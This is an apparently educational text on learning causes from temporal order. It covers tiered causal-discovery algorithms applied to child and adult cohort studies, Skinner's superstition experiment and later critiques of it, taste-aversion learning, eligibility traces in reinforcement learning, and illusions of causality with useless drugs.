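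Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent. The collider A → B ← C is not equivalent to the other three because it implies different independencies. Two independent causes become correlated once their common effect is known. For example, an empty tank and a flat battery are unrelated faults, but if a car won't start and its battery is fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. If A and C have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with B but none with each other, their correlation among children with the same B is −0.43. A learner who finds this pattern can direct both arrows into B without any information about time.

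Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl turned this into a general test in 1990. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes are not linked to each other.

Stronger assumptions can sometimes make it possible to recover the direction of causation. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (Yanashima, Kanamori and Suzuki, 2026) assumes linear relationships in which the random variation does not follow a normal distribution. If A causes B, subtracting the part of B that A predicts leaves a remainder independent of A, while subtracting the part of A that B predicts leaves a remainder that still depends on B. This difference shows which variable is the cause. Foraita and colleagues chose a method with fewer assumptions about distributions because they thought such assumptions implausible for their data.

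### How many graphs an order removes

For three variables, knowing the order reduces the number of possible loop-free graphs from 25 to 8. The reduction grows quickly with more variables. For n variables, a known order leaves 2^(n(n − 1)/2) graphs, because each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has either a forward arrow or none.

| Variables | Loop-free graphs | Graphs that fit a known order | Fraction left |
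|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 8 | about 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 1,024 | about 1 in 29 |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10^18 | 3.5 × 10^13 | about 1 in 119,000 |

Knowing the order also lets the algorithm distinguish graphs that it could not tell apart from data alone. The 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 Markov equivalence classes, and without an order the algorithm could identify only the class, even with unlimited data. But the 8 graphs consistent with the order are all in different classes. Zhou and Chang (2021) explain in *Complexity analysis of Bayesian learning of high-dimensional DAG models* that two equivalent graphs with the same order must be identical, because equivalent graphs have the same links and the order fixes the direction of every link.

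Even so, a complete order of the 51 variables in the children's study would leave 2^1275 graphs, a number with 384 digits. No program could check them one at a time, but a known order also lets the learner split the problem into small parts.

### Choosing causes among predecessors

When the order is complete, the learner can identify each variable's direct causes from among its predecessors. It can do this separately for each variable, because arrows that all point forward can never form a loop. Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, describe the simplest method: regress each variable on all its predecessors and keep those that help to predict it when the others are included.

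Given the correlations above and the order A, B, C, the learner regresses C on A and B and gets a coefficient of zero for A and 0.5 for B. It therefore draws B → C but not A → C. Regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 0.6, so the learner also draws A → B, which completes the chain A → B → C.

The method takes the direction of every arrow from the order it is given. Given the order C, B, A, it would return the chain C → B → A, which fits the data just as well, so the mistake could not be detected from the data. Given the order A, C, B, it would draw arrows from A to C, from A to B and from C to B. The extra arrow from A to C appears because this order places B, the true cause of C, after C.

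Some programs can infer the order from the data. Gao, Ding and Aragam (2020) study one in *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs*. It adds only modestly to the computing time, but it relies on an assumption about how much of each variable's variation its causes leave unexplained. In the simplest version, that amount must be the same for every variable. A learner given the order does not need this assumption.

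A health study rarely supplies a complete order, because it measures many variables in each of a few waves. Shojaie and Chen show that simple regressions then produce false arrows. Suppose screen time in the first wave shortens sleep in the second, and short sleep lowers well-being in the second. A regression of second-wave well-being on first-wave variables alone will make screen time appear to affect well-being directly. Adding sleep to the regression removes this false arrow. But if well-being affects sleep, instead of the reverse, then sleep is a collider, and holding it fixed makes screen time and well-being look connected when they are not. The learner therefore has to try different sets of variables to find out which ones to hold fixed.

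### How the PC algorithm works

The PC algorithm carries out that search. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published it in 1991, and its name comes from their first names. They explain the theory in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which they wrote with Richard Scheines.

Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, illustrate the algorithm with an invented children's study. It has seven variables: parental education and breastfeeding from early life; screen time, sleep and well-being from childhood; and physical activity and BMI from adolescence. The true graph has seven arrows. Without any information about time, the algorithm works as follows:

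1. It links every pair of variables, which makes 21 links.
2. It tests each linked pair for independence, first without holding anything fixed, then holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on. As soon as it finds a set that makes the pair independent, it deletes the link. Parental education and sleep, for example, are correlated, but screen time screens off one from the other. If every test gives the right answer, 7 links remain.
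3. It looks for colliders. Breastfeeding and sleep are both linked to well-being but not to each other. They become independent once parental education is held fixed, without any need to hold well-being fixed, and holding well-being fixed as well can make them dependent again. Both arrows must therefore point into well-being.
4. It directs any remaining link if the opposite direction would create a loop or a collider that step 3 did not find. The computer scientist Christopher Meek worked out the rules for this step in 1995. In the example they do not apply to any link.

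The algorithm ends with 2 of the 7 links directed. Each of the other 5 could still point either way, although not every combination of directions is possible.

This reasoning assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables, and that any independence in the data comes from the graph's structure, not from effects that cancel exactly. For example, if exercise reduced BMI by burning energy but raised it by the same amount by increasing appetite, the algorithm would find no correlation between exercise and BMI and could delete a real link.

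Small samples are a more practical problem. With 100 children, a test at the 1 per cent significance level treats any correlation weaker than about 0.26 as zero. With 1,000 children, the threshold is about 0.08. The algorithm never restores a deleted link, and later steps rely on the links that remain, so one early mistake can cause several others.

### Adding the stages of life

Bang and colleagues study a tiered version of the algorithm, in which the user first sorts the variables into stages, or tiers. The user does not specify an order within a stage. The algorithm uses the stages in three ways.

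When the algorithm tests whether two variables are independent, it never controls for a variable from a later stage than both. A later event cannot be a common cause of the two or a step on the way from one to the other, so it is never needed to explain their correlation. Skipping these tests also makes the algorithm less likely to drop a real link by mistake. Suppose a real but weak link has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing each test. It passes all of four tests 66 per cent of the time, but all of ten tests only 35 per cent of the time.

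The algorithm also uses the order of measurements to find colliders. If two unlinked variables are both linked to a variable in a later stage, the arrows must meet there, so the algorithm does not need a test to establish the collider. It does not create a collider that would require an arrow from a later stage to an earlier one. Finally, it points every remaining link between stages forward before it applies Meek's rules.

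In the invented study, the link between parental education and screen time must now run from parental education, in early life, to screen time, in childhood. This also means that the link between screen time and sleep must run from screen time to sleep, although both belong to the same stage. If sleep affected screen time, screen time would be a collider between parental education and sleep, and the algorithm would have found it in step 3. A link from childhood to adolescence settles the direction of a link within adolescence in the same way. The algorithm now directs 6 of the 7 links, all except the one between parental education and breastfeeding, which are both in the first stage.

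Running the ordinary algorithm and then reversing any arrows that point backwards in time would be simpler, but an early error may already have caused others. Bang and colleagues give an example with four variables, in which A comes first and B, C and D share a later stage. A single faulty test makes the algorithm miss a collider at D. If the algorithm applies Meek's rules before it uses the time order, it draws two arrows from later variables into A. If it uses the time order first, it recovers the whole true graph despite the faulty test.

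### A larger set of candidates, but fewer errors

With perfect tests, a correct order can only shorten the list of candidate graphs or leave it unchanged. With real samples, it can lengthen the list. In another example from Bang and colleagues, the true graph links every pair among A, B, C and D except A and D, and its equivalence class contains 10 graphs. The ordinary algorithm wrongly finds that B and C are independent once D is fixed, so it deletes their link and returns 3 candidates, none of them correct. The tiered algorithm is given the information that D came last, so it never runs the faulty test. It returns 6 candidates, including the true graph. A shorter list therefore doesn't show that an algorithm has learned more, since it may have excluded the true graph by mistake.

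Bang and colleagues tested how often the order helps by simulating samples of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 observations from random graphs with 10, 20 or 40 variables. They sorted each graph's variables into five stages and gave the algorithm all five, a coarser division into two, or no order. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. They measured recall, the share of true features that the algorithm found, and precision, the share of its findings that were true.

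Recall of links improved as the order became more detailed, with little or no loss of precision. This is more interesting than better arrows would be, because the order doesn't directly show whether two variables are linked. Recall improved because the algorithm skipped tests that could delete true links. For direct and indirect causes, both recall and precision clearly improved, and contradictory arrows became less common. There were exceptions, such as a slight fall in the precision of colliders in sparse graphs with a lenient significance threshold. Correcting the arrows afterwards helped much less and could not recover any missing links.

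These simulations isolate how much a correct order helps a learner with limited data. The order was always right, there were no hidden common causes, and the data followed the normal distribution that the tests assumed. Real studies may violate all three conditions.

### What the order changed in the children's data

Bang and colleagues also applied the algorithm to 37 variables from the German children in IDEFICS/I.Family. They ran it without an order, with the variables ordered by the three waves, and with a finer order that also separated early events such as pregnancy and breastfeeding.

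| Order supplied | Links | Directed links | Contradictory links | Arrows against the known order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | 6 | 16 |
| Three waves | 64 | 48 | 4 | 3 |
| Finer order | 62 | 52 | 4 | None possible |

Without the order, 16 of the directed links, a third of the total, pointed backwards in time. Those arrows must be wrong, so they are a useful measure of how unreliable the ordinary algorithm was on these data. The tiered algorithm cannot draw a backward arrow between stages, so the absence of such arrows is no evidence that its other arrows are right. Repeated measurements provide better evidence, because a child's habits at one examination ought to be linked to the same habits at the next. The algorithm found some of these expected arrows only when it had the order.

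Foraita and colleagues analysed data from all eight countries and obtained a graph with 104 links, 12 of them undirected. The graph had no direct arrow from early diet, sleep, screen time, physical activity or well-being to BMI six years later. All five had possible indirect routes to BMI, mostly through insulin resistance, in which the body responds poorly to the hormone that controls blood sugar.

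These routes are weaker evidence than they appear, because none consists entirely of directed arrows. The shortest route from each habit ends in an undirected link between insulin resistance and BMI. The habits may affect weight along these routes if insulin resistance raises BMI, but not if excess weight causes insulin resistance, as other research suggests it can. The direction cannot be determined from the time order because insulin resistance and BMI were both measured at the last examination.

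Foraita and colleagues checked how much the graph depended on which children were in the sample by drawing 100 new samples from the original data, allowing the same child to appear more than once. Of the 104 links, 36 appeared in more than 80 of the resulting graphs, but 50 appeared in half of them or fewer. For each early habit, 75 to 84 graphs contained at least one possible route to later BMI, although the route differed between graphs. None of the 100 graphs had a direct arrow from an early habit to BMI six years later.

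Foraita and colleagues argue that this absence is informative even if the study missed some common causes. A hidden common cause normally adds a correlation between two variables, and can remove one only by coincidentally cancelling it out. But the study could have missed a weak direct effect, and missing links are not always reliable. The main graph has no link between a child's BMI at one examination and the same child's BMI at the next. This is hard to believe, and 95 of the 100 resampled graphs did connect these measurements in sequence.

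### Scoring whole graphs

An algorithm can also use the order without running separate tests of independence. Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen (2025), in *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information*, introduce Temporal Greedy Equivalence Search, or TGES, which scores whole graphs by how well they fit the data. The score is

log-likelihood − (number of parameters / 2) × log n,

where the log-likelihood measures fit and n is the sample size. The second term penalises complicated graphs, which would otherwise always fit best. Any graph with a backward arrow gets a score of minus infinity.

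TGES starts with no links. It keeps adding the link that raises the score most until no addition helps, then tries removing and reversing links, and repeats the cycle until nothing improves the score. After each change, it points links between stages from the earlier stage to the later one and works out which other directions follow. The penalty determines how strong a link must be to be included. The correlation that remains after accounting for the variable's other causes must exceed about 0.05 with 3,145 people, and about 0.21 with 100.

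Larsen and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 simulated graphs, each with 7 to 20 variables divided into three stages. TGES found more of the true links than the tiered PC algorithm, with slightly lower precision. It also found links more accurately than the same kind of search without the order. Using the order only at the end detected links less accurately than ignoring it, because that method deleted any link whose arrow pointed backwards, even when the link was real. Every simulated sample had 10,000 observations, so the comparison is little help in judging which algorithm is better with 100.

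The researchers then used TGES on 22 variables from 3,145 Danish men born in 1953 and followed to about age 65. Two experts had drawn a causal graph with 30 arrows for the same variables. When Larsen and colleagues adjusted the penalty so that TGES also produced 30 links, 10 of them matched the experts' links, compared with about 4 expected from random guessing. Of the 10 shared links, 8 had the same direction, but most of them ran between stages, so the order of measurements had already fixed their direction.

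An earlier analysis with a tiered PC algorithm had also matched 10 of the experts' 30 links, but not the same 10. The experts' graph may also be wrong, so the disagreements do not show who was wrong. Even with a correct time order and data on more than 3,000 people, different methods can still disagree about which links exist.

### Hidden causes

The order of measurements can rule out arrows from later variables to earlier ones, but it can't show that an earlier variable causes a later one. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) points out that sorting variables into stages restricts the direction of links between groups but can't encode the knowledge that two groups have no links. The algorithm therefore has to rely on the data to rule out forward arrows.

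The data may not expose a false arrow if the real cause of the correlation was not recorded. Suppose that unrecorded money troubles shorten a child's sleep at six and raise the child's BMI at twelve. If money troubles have a correlation of −0.5 with sleep and 0.5 with BMI, sleep and BMI will have a correlation of −0.25, which a study of 5,000 children would almost certainly detect. Controlling for the recorded variables would not remove this correlation. Given only sleep and BMI, the ordinary PC algorithm would leave the link undirected, while the tiered algorithm would draw an arrow from sleep to BMI. The order of measurements is correct, but using it makes the wrong conclusion look more definite, and recruiting more children would not help.

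Another algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for hidden common causes. With a time order, its result could be that sleep may affect BMI or that something else may affect both. Allowing for hidden causes leaves more links unexplained. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a way to handle hidden causes one stage at a time, by looking for links within each stage and links to it from earlier stages. In a doctoral thesis, Bang (2025) also studies how to add a time order to FCI.

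Medical researchers often face this problem. In *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 studies that used algorithms to find causal graphs. They list unmeasured common causes among the usual difficulties, and more than a fifth of the studies noted that their samples were small.

### When a late record hides an early event

The tiered algorithm relies on the order in which things happened, but they may be recorded much later. Larsen and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a test as a child and has a genetic analysis only as an adult. The person's genes could still have affected the test score. *Causal ASCEND* (2026), which describes an algorithm for biological data, uses biological knowledge rather than recording dates to place genetic variables before gene activity. The children's study also places birth weight before childhood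 BMI, although both entered the data in the first wave.

Diseases are harder to place in the order of events, as with the smoker's undiagnosed tumour. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 children have a slow muscle disease that nobody has noticed. It makes them tire easily, and 60 of them are inactive at the first examination, compared with 1,980 of the 9,900 healthy children. By the second examination, doctors have diagnosed all 100.

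| At the first examination | Children | Diagnosed later | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 2,040 | 60 | 2.9% |
| Active | 7,960 | 40 | 0.5% |

Inactive children are almost six times as likely to receive the diagnosis, although inactivity does not cause the disease. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation. An algorithm that places activity in the first stage and the disease in the second will draw an arrow from inactivity to disease. More data cannot correct this error, because the ordering rules out the true arrow, from disease to inactivity.

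The best remedy is to date the disease from its onset, perhaps by testing blood samples stored at the first examination. If the onset is unknown, researchers can put the disease and the habit in the same stage, which loses some information but still lets the algorithm draw the true arrow. They can also leave out children diagnosed soon after the first examination. If the disease never stays hidden for more than three years, a child diagnosed four or more years after the examination did not yet have it when researchers recorded the child's habits. If an association remains among these children, it cannot be because the disease had already changed their behaviour, although a hidden common cause could still explain it.

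## Pigeons fed by a clock: learning from what came just before a reward

The algorithms in the children's study worked on thousands of finished records, but an animal has to learn while it acts, often from a handful of occasions. One simple way to do that is to repeat whatever it was doing just before something good happened. *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, a 1948 paper by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes what happens under this rule when the action has no effect.

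Skinner kept pigeons at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing, so no action had any effect on the food. Six of the eight birds still developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these habits had been noticeable before the regular feeding began.

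Skinner wrote that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food, and compared the bird to a card player with a ritual for changing their luck. He held that food strengthens a response merely because it arrives after the response and close to it in time. These are two of Hume's three marks of causation, priority and contiguity. Skinner's explanation did not require the bird to believe anything.

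### The feedback loop

Skinner's account works as a loop:

1. The food happens to arrive while the bird is turning.
2. The bird then turns more often.
3. Because it turns more often, the next food is more likely to arrive just after a turn.
4. If it does, the habit grows stronger still. Turns that bring no food weaken the habit, but if the wait is short they do not cancel the gain.

A simple model shows how fast this can go. Suppose a bird has five actions, each with a weight of 1, and chooses among them in proportion to their weights. Each feeding adds 5 to the weight of the action that came just before it. After one feeding, the lucky action has a weight of 6 out of 10, so the bird performs it 60 per cent of the time instead of 20. If the second feeding also follows that action, the share rises to 73 per cent, and after a third to 80. About a third of such birds would have their first four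 feedings all follow the same action. The birds start out identical, and luck gives them different rituals. (The model leaves out the weakening in step 4.)

Skinner found that a 15-second interval between feedings was very effective at producing habits, and a one-minute interval much less so. After a longer wait, the bird is less likely to be doing the same thing when food arrives, and it has repeated the action more often without being fed. Once a habit existed, though, it could survive long waits. One bird, fed once a minute, developed a sideways hop. When Skinner stopped the feedings, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hop returned when the feedings resumed. After he extinguished the hop again, the bird began walking around the cage instead.

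If the loop explains these habits, they should differ from bird to bird, and whatever a bird does most often just before food should tend to become its most common behavior. Later researchers tested both predictions.

### The same habits in different birds

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, fed four pigeons regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. They gave each bird 64 feedings a day for weeks and recorded what it was doing in each second between feedings. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning, flapping their wings or pecking the floor. Eventually, all four pecked at the wall that held the feeder as the next feeding approached.

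How this pecking began is hard to explain with Skinner's loop. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than on anything else. This action was closest in time to the food more often than any other, so the loop should have strengthened it, but it disappeared abruptly. One bird stopped between its seventh and eighth sessions and began pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. In the five-action model, an action that had never gained any weight would have to replace the one with the most.

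The birds had nevertheless learned when food was due. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds would get no food for another eight. Two birds pecked less between about the twelfth and seventeenth seconds. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the passing of time had come to trigger pecking, a pigeon's natural response to food, much as a signal for food made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They did not think this explained every case.

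In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas reported nine further experiments, most with four birds and food every 15 seconds. Their pigeons rarely pecked the wall, which counts against that explanation, but they too behaved almost identically to one another. They often circled away after eating, then returned to the feeder wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts. This pattern appeared within the first two days.

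Timberlake and Lucas then used food rewards to train two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, and afterwards fed all four by the clock. The birds were already performing these actions often, so accidental rewards should have kept the trained actions going. Instead, both actions declined rapidly, and the usual movements along the wall replaced them.

In another experiment, the researchers withheld food if a bird stayed close to the feeder. All four birds still began stepping and bobbing along the wall, although they missed meals by doing so. One never stopped. The other three stepped and bobbed less over time, but one instead stood off to the side and two circled, which birds had also done in earlier experiments. An action that appears even when it prevents the reward can hardly have arisen because it came just before the reward.

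Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers feeding behaviour that pigeons already have. When they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when looking for scattered grain. The other two still did some of their bobbing at the walls, so the birds' behaviour only partly matched natural foraging. Evidence from other species also supports the conclusion. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes a comparison in which ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons, whereas chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

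Skinner may have seen a different ritual in each bird because he did not sort the movements systematically or take account of when they occurred between feedings. Timberlake and Lucas saw almost all of his rituals in their own pigeons, but as parts of one sequence. Skinner could therefore have recorded one bird as a turner and another as a head-swinger when both birds did both.

### What is left of Skinner's claim

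Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that accidental rewards rarely create or maintain a habit, and that when they do, the effect is brief. Pigeons trained to peck a key for food generally peck much less, often hardly at all, once the food comes whether or not they peck. Therapists have in effect run the same test on people by providing attention, food or breaks on a timer to reduce harmful behaviour such as self-injury. This treatment usually works well, although Skinner's loop predicts that it will often make the behaviour worse, because some of the rewards are bound to arrive just after it.

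López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025) defend more of Skinner's view in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*. They argue that closeness in time is enough for a reward to strengthen an action, and that the effect falls exponentially as the delay grows. They accept that rewards strengthen some actions more than others, and that an animal's species and surroundings influence which actions it tries.

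They also describe an experiment that shows how much it adds when a reward really depends on the animal's behavior. Hungry rats that receive a food pellet every so often tend to drink a lot of water between pellets. One group normally waited 90 seconds for a pellet but could cut the wait to 30 seconds by licking the water spout 30 times. Each of these rats had a partner that received pellets at the same moments but had no control over them. The rats with control licked about four times as much, and the food schedule cannot explain the difference because both groups had the same one. López-Tolsa and Pellón would still attribute the difference to closeness in time, added up over many pellets.

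So the order and closeness of events do affect what animals learn, but Skinner's experiment is poor evidence that one coincidence can turn an arbitrary action into a ritual. It is also poor evidence about what pigeons take to be a cause, because a bird that bobs its head when food is due may not be trying to bring the food. According to Inside Science, a science news service, Peter Killeen published an experiment in 1978 in which pigeons had to indicate whether their own action or chance had produced an outcome, and they did about as well as people.

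### When a doubtful link is worth acting on

An animal that often acts on false links may still do better than one that waits for proof. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko modelled this in 2009, and Inside Science gives the example of a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat. Acting on a doubtful link pays when

p × b > c,

where p is the probability that the link is real, b is the benefit of acting if it is, and c is the cost of acting.

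Suppose that running away uses 1 unit of food and escaping a cat is worth 100 units. Running is then worthwhile on average whenever the probability of a cat is above 1 per cent. If one rustle in 50 comes from a cat, a mouse that always runs uses 50 units over 50 rustles and gains 100. Although it runs needlessly 49 times, it ends up 50 units better off than a mouse that never runs.

The inequality justifies running at a rustle, but the mouse would be wrong to conclude that rustles usually mean cats. A mouse that could tell a cat from the wind would run only once and finish 99 units ahead, so it would be worth giving up as many as 49 units to learn the difference. The argument therefore favours acting on weak evidence mainly when better evidence is hard to get or would come too late.

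Someone who chooses b and c after seeing an animal's behaviour can make almost any habit look sensible, so the argument explains little until someone measures both. Skinner's pigeons at least lost little by their habits, because a caged bird has little else to do between meals. If Timberlake and Lucas are right, the pigeons also partly inherited this behaviour, because searching the ground near a recent meal does find food in a field, even though it achieves nothing in a cage where a clock controls the feeding.

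### Which event a sick rat blames

What a rat learns to avoid depends on the kind of harm it suffers, not only on what came just before. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They made some rats ill, with an injection or radiation, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. In an address printed in 1981, Garcia recalled that several journals had rejected the result.

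Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the experiment lacked control groups. Illness might simply make rats wary of tastes for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, without the rats connecting the two events. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but do not last. In 1981 they ruled them out as the explanation by giving each trained rat both an illness and a shock, one right after the cue and the other a day later. Several days afterwards, they tested whether the rat avoided the cue. A single pairing had these results:

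| Cue while drinking | Illness came next | Shock came next |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Almost complete avoidance | No sign of learning |
| Flash of light | No sign of learning | Almost complete avoidance |

The cue came first in all four groups, so order alone cannot explain the pattern. The rats behaved as though they had strong priors about which kinds of events go together. Such priors make sense in nature, where food often causes sickness and a flash of light does not.

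Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes much later, although a far shorter delay prevents an association in most other kinds of learning. Domjan puts the delays at four to six hours. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin made rats sick by spinning them on a turntable. The rats avoided saccharin they had drunk up to nine hours before the spinning, even though they had seen, heard and done many other things in between.

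In all of these experiments, the rats wrongly treated saccharin as the cause of an illness produced by an injection, radiation or a turntable. But wild rats don't encounter these procedures, and giving up one new food usually does them little harm, whereas eating a poison again may kill them. By Foster and Kokko's inequality, one bad experience is therefore enough to justify avoiding a new food.

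Past experience also matters. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) used the fact that mice connect later sickness with a new flavour but not with a familiar one. This is reasonable, because a mouse that has often eaten a food safely already has evidence that it is harmless.

### Eligibility traces

Programmers face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. When a reward arrives, the program must work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit. A common solution is the eligibility trace, a number that records how recently each state or action occurred. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) analyses the best-known version, TD(λ), which Richard Sutton published in 1988.

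The program keeps a value V for each event, which is its estimate of how much reward will follow. At each step it calculates an error, the difference between what it now expects and what it expected before:

δ = R + γ × V(next event) − V(current event).

R is the reward just received, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then updates its traces and values:

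z(s) ← γ × λ × z(s) for every event s, then add 1 to the trace of the current event;

V(s) ← V(s) + α × δ × z(s) for every event s.

The number λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the traces fade, and α sets how much the program learns from each error. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.8, an event one step back gets 80 per cent as much credit as the latest event, and an event two steps back gets 64 per cent.

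Suppose that in each trial a simulated pigeon first presses a lever or grooms itself, then turns around or stands still. At the end it receives food, worth 1, if and only if it pressed the lever. All values start at zero, and α is 0.1.

In the first trial the pigeon presses, turns and gets food. Nothing happens after the press, so the first error is zero. When the food arrives, the error is 1. The trace of the turn is 1 and that of the press has faded to 0.8, so the turn gains 0.1 and the press only 0.08. The program has given most credit to the irrelevant action because it came last. Three more trials with different combinations correct this:

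| Trial | Press | Turn | Stand still | Groom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Press, turn, food | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Groom, turn, no food | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3. Press, stand still, food | 0.152 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| 4. Groom, stand still, no food | 0.152 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.004 |
| Long-run average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The value of pressing overtakes the value of turning in the third trial. After the fourth, turning and standing still have the same value, so the program favors neither. The last row shows where the values settle if the four combinations remain equally common and the program learns in small steps. Turning has a value of 0.5 only because food follows half of all trials. Whether turning helps depends on how its value compares with that of standing still, just as contingency compares the outcome with and without a cause.

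The fading trace misplaces some credit at first, but it lets the program discover the lever. With λ = 0, the program would look back only one step, and pressing and grooming would both settle at 0.5, so it would never learn which action brought the food.

The correction depends on the pigeon varying its actions. If it always presses and then turns, both actions end up with a value of 1, and the program can't detect that the turn is unnecessary. A program that always repeats the sequence that looks best can get stuck this way, in a version of Skinner's loop, so programmers usually make such programs try other actions now and then.

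Even many varied trials will not help if something else causes both the action and the reward, like the flood in the example of the cellar pump. The feeder might hum just before it delivers food, and the hum might make the pigeon turn. Turning will then keep its high value even though it does not bring the food.

### Why recent events get more credit

Daley and colleagues call the general rule the recency heuristic. In its weak form, the credit for an earlier event may stay the same or shrink as the reward gets further away, but must never grow. One reason for the rule is that causes and effects are often close together. Daley and colleagues add that the calculation can go wrong without it. They prove that methods of this type that follow the weak rule converge on the correct values under standard conditions, and they give an example in which breaking the rule prevents this.

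The example has two states and no rewards, so the true value of both states is zero. At each step, the program stays where it is with probability 0.4 and switches to the other state with probability 0.6. The discount γ is 0.9. The program corrects each state with the error from one step later, instead of the error that occurs at that state.

Suppose the program wrongly assigns the first state a value of 1 and the second a value of −1. From the first state, the discounted value of the next state averages 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.18, so the average error is −0.18 − 1 = −1.18, which would be a useful correction. In the second state the average error is +1.18. But because of the delay, the first state receives the error from whichever state the program enters next. That error averages 0.4 × (−1.18) + 0.6 × 1.18 = 0.236, or 0.21 after discounting. A full correction therefore moves the first state's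 value from 1 to 1.21 and the second's from −1 to −1.21. Both values move further from zero with each round, without limit.

Breaking the rule does not always lead to this, and credit does not have to fade smoothly. Daley and colleagues tested several patterns of credit on a simulated random walk through 19 states, with a reward of +1 at one end and −1 at the other. Patterns that faded in stages did slightly better than the usual smooth decline when the program learned in large steps. The program did worse when all credit was cut off after 10 or 20 steps, so reaching far back mattered more than the exact shape of the curve.

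The rule is still awkward for a learner that knows an effect takes time. A rat that feels sick should give little credit to what happened a second ago and more to what it ate some hours earlier. Daley and colleagues think that using such knowledge safely will probably require a different kind of error signal. An ordinary trace also fades too quickly to link the food to the sickness. One that keeps 90 per cent of its strength each second has 0.2 per cent left after a minute and practically nothing after an hour. A trace that lasted for hours would also give credit to nearly everything the rat did in between.

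Animals' brains seem to have special ways to connect flavours with later illness. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) examined cells that release the chemical messenger acetylcholine in the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about threats. The cells released acetylcholine when an animal drank something new and again when it later felt sick, which helped the animal learn to avoid the flavour. Zimmerman and colleagues found that the brain's representation of a flavour becomes active again when signals of sickness arrive after the meal. If so, a rule that favours recent activity could still pick out a flavour tasted hours before.

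## Recovery after a useless medicine: improvement that would have come anyway

A rat that falls ill after eating something new avoids that food. People similarly credit a medicine when they feel better after taking it, although most colds, headaches and bad backs improve without one. Psychologists study this inference with invented patients and a useless drug. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard task. Participants imagine that they are doctors and see patients one at a time, usually 40 or 50 in total. For each patient, they learn first whether the person took the drug and then whether the person recovered. At the end, they rate the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

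In some versions the participants decide who gets the drug. Either way, patients recover equally often with and without it, so the contingency is zero and the correct rating is 0. When most patients recover, the average rating is often around 50. (Researchers have also given this task to language models, as a later section describes.)

### Sixty recoveries and no effect

Suppose that 80 of 100 patients take the drug, and that 75 per cent of patients recover whether they take it or not.

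| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Did not take it | 15 | 5 | 20 |

People recover at the same rate with the drug as without it, so the contingency is 60/80 − 15/20 = 0. But the participant has watched 60 people take the drug and then get better, and only 15 get better without it.

Even when a drug does nothing, the number of patients who take it and then recover depends on how common treatment and recovery are. If 80 patients take the drug and 75 per cent recover, there will be 60 such cases. There will be 20 if only 25 per cent recover, and 15 if 75 per cent recover but only 20 patients take the drug. Matute and colleagues report that people rate a useless drug more highly when recovery is common and when treatment is common, especially when both are.

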